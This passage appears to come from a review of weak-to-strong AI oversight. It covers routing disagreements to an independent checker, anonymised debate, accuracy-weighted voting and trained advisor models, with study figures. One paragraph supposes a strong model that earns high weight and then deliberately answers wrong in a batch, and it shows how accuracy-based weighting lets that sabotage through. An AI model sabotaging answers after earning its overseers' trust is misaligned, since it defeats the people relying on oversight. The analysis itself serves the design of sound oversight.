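Sending the case to an independent checker gives better protection but takes more work. In the example, the checker has to examine 34% of cases, and the strong model is right in four fifths of them. A less accurate overseer would raise more false alarms. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would send the checker 42% of cases, and the strong model would be right in 86% of those. People who keep finding nothing wrong may also check less carefully over time.

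Weak and strong models sometimes disagree because the strong model is unsure and might have answered differently on another attempt. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) accounts for this by weighing how much the models disagree against the strong model's uncertainty when deciding whether to replace the weak model's answer with the strong model's. For an overseer, however, that uncertainty is a good reason to call the checker.

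### Speaking order and hidden names

Sometimes the two models have to communicate, for example when no checker is available. Xu and colleagues found that letting the strong model answer first increases its influence. This helps when the strong model is right, but the overseer then forms its view after reading that answer, so it is no longer an independent check.

Another option is to hide who wrote each answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates among five copies of a model, each of which saw its own previous answer and one other copy's. The standard prompt labeled which answer was the copy's own, while the anonymous prompt listed both in random order without attribution.

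With labels, Qwen-32B adopted the other copy's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. When an agent was right and its partner wrong, hiding the labels reduced its switches to the wrong answer by 64.3%. When the agent was wrong and its partner right, hiding them reduced corrections by 14.9%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same across the models and sets of questions.

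The wording of the prompt may explain part of the effect. The standard prompt asked each agent for an updated answer based on the other agents' opinions, which an agent could read as an instruction to follow them. This might also explain why labels made agents less attached to their own answers, even though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers marked as their own.

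Anonymity would do more harm in an unequal pair. An overseer that doesn't know which answer came from the strong model can't give that answer extra weight for the model's better record. If it chose between the answers at random, accuracy in the example would be 80%, 10 points below the strong model alone. Choi and colleagues compared a "doctor" with a general assistant, and hiding names reduced deference to both by a third. But both were the same model with different instructions and were about equally accurate, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one agent really is the expert.

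### Weights and the price of deference

Instead of hiding which model is stronger, a system can weight each answer by measured accuracy. For two options and independent errors, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the best weight for a model with accuracy *p* as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same rule and shows that equal votes are best when all the models are equally accurate. In the example, the strong model's weight is 2.20 and the overseer's is 0.85, so the overseer loses every disagreement and accuracy is 90%, the same as without the overseer.

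Three such overseers that agreed would outvote the strong model, since 3 × 0.85 is 2.55. But outvoting it is justified only if the overseers' errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judge models was worth only about 2.2 independent votes, with all nine wrong on 5.1% of items. Larger panels don't necessarily solve the problem. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

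Giving the weaker model's votes a small weight can still help if the stronger model answers several times. Ali had two models answer 98 questions about digital forensics 24 times each. Qwen3.6-27B scored 31.1% alone and Gemma-4-31B scored 22.4%. Counting their votes equally gave 30.6%, but reducing the weight of Gemma's votes to between a twelfth and a sixth of Qwen's raised the score to 32.7%. At that weight, Gemma could break ties among Qwen's answers without overruling a clear majority. The improvement came from only two questions, so it may not be reliable.

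Weights based on past accuracy have a more serious drawback: they remove the overseer's protection when the strong model is wrong or hostile. Suppose the strong model deliberately gives a wrong answer in every case of one batch. A rule that always follows it scores 0%. The score is 29% if the overseer wins 41% of disagreements, and about two thirds if a checker settles them all. Past accuracy can't be used to predict this failure, since the strong model earned its weight before it turned hostile.

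Giving weaker agents more say offers some protection, which may be why the teams studied by Pappu and colleagues resisted a saboteur so well. It also reduces accuracy whenever the strong model is honest and usually right. Sending disagreements to a checker avoids most of this trade-off, because the overseer's objection can trigger a check without overruling the strong model.

### A small model that usefully guides a larger one

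A weaker model can usefully influence a stronger one if developers train it to do so. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models to write advice for larger ones. For each problem, the advisor writes a few suggestions, the larger model reads them and answers, and the advisor receives a reward based on that answer. Training changes only the advisor, so the larger model can be one that customers can use but not modify.

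To save money, Asawa and colleagues trained each advisor with a cheap partner and then used it with a more capable one. The table shows two of the tasks: calculating the tax a person owes from their details and the filing instructions, and translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, into English. Translation scores measure similarity to a reference translation, and a human expert scores 51.6.

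| Task | Larger model | Alone | With a trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| Tax | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Kalamang | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |

The tax test had only 25 problems, so GPT-5.2's improvement amounts to four or five problems. On software problems, an advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3 without reducing the share the model fixed.

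The tax advisor helped only after training. Before that, it lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. In this task, the larger model wrote its own answer and then revised it after reading the advice, so an untrained weak model can make a stronger model's work much worse by commenting on it. The advisor also has to know something useful that the larger model doesn't. On MATH-500, where GPT-4o mini already knew the material well, training an advisor brought no significant improvement.

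However, an advisor isn't a substitute for an overseer. Training an advisor requires scoring the larger model's answers, and there is no reliable way to do that when nobody can tell whether a strong model is right. If the scores came from a judge that accepts plausible mistakes, the training could teach a small model to steer a larger one towards those mistakes.
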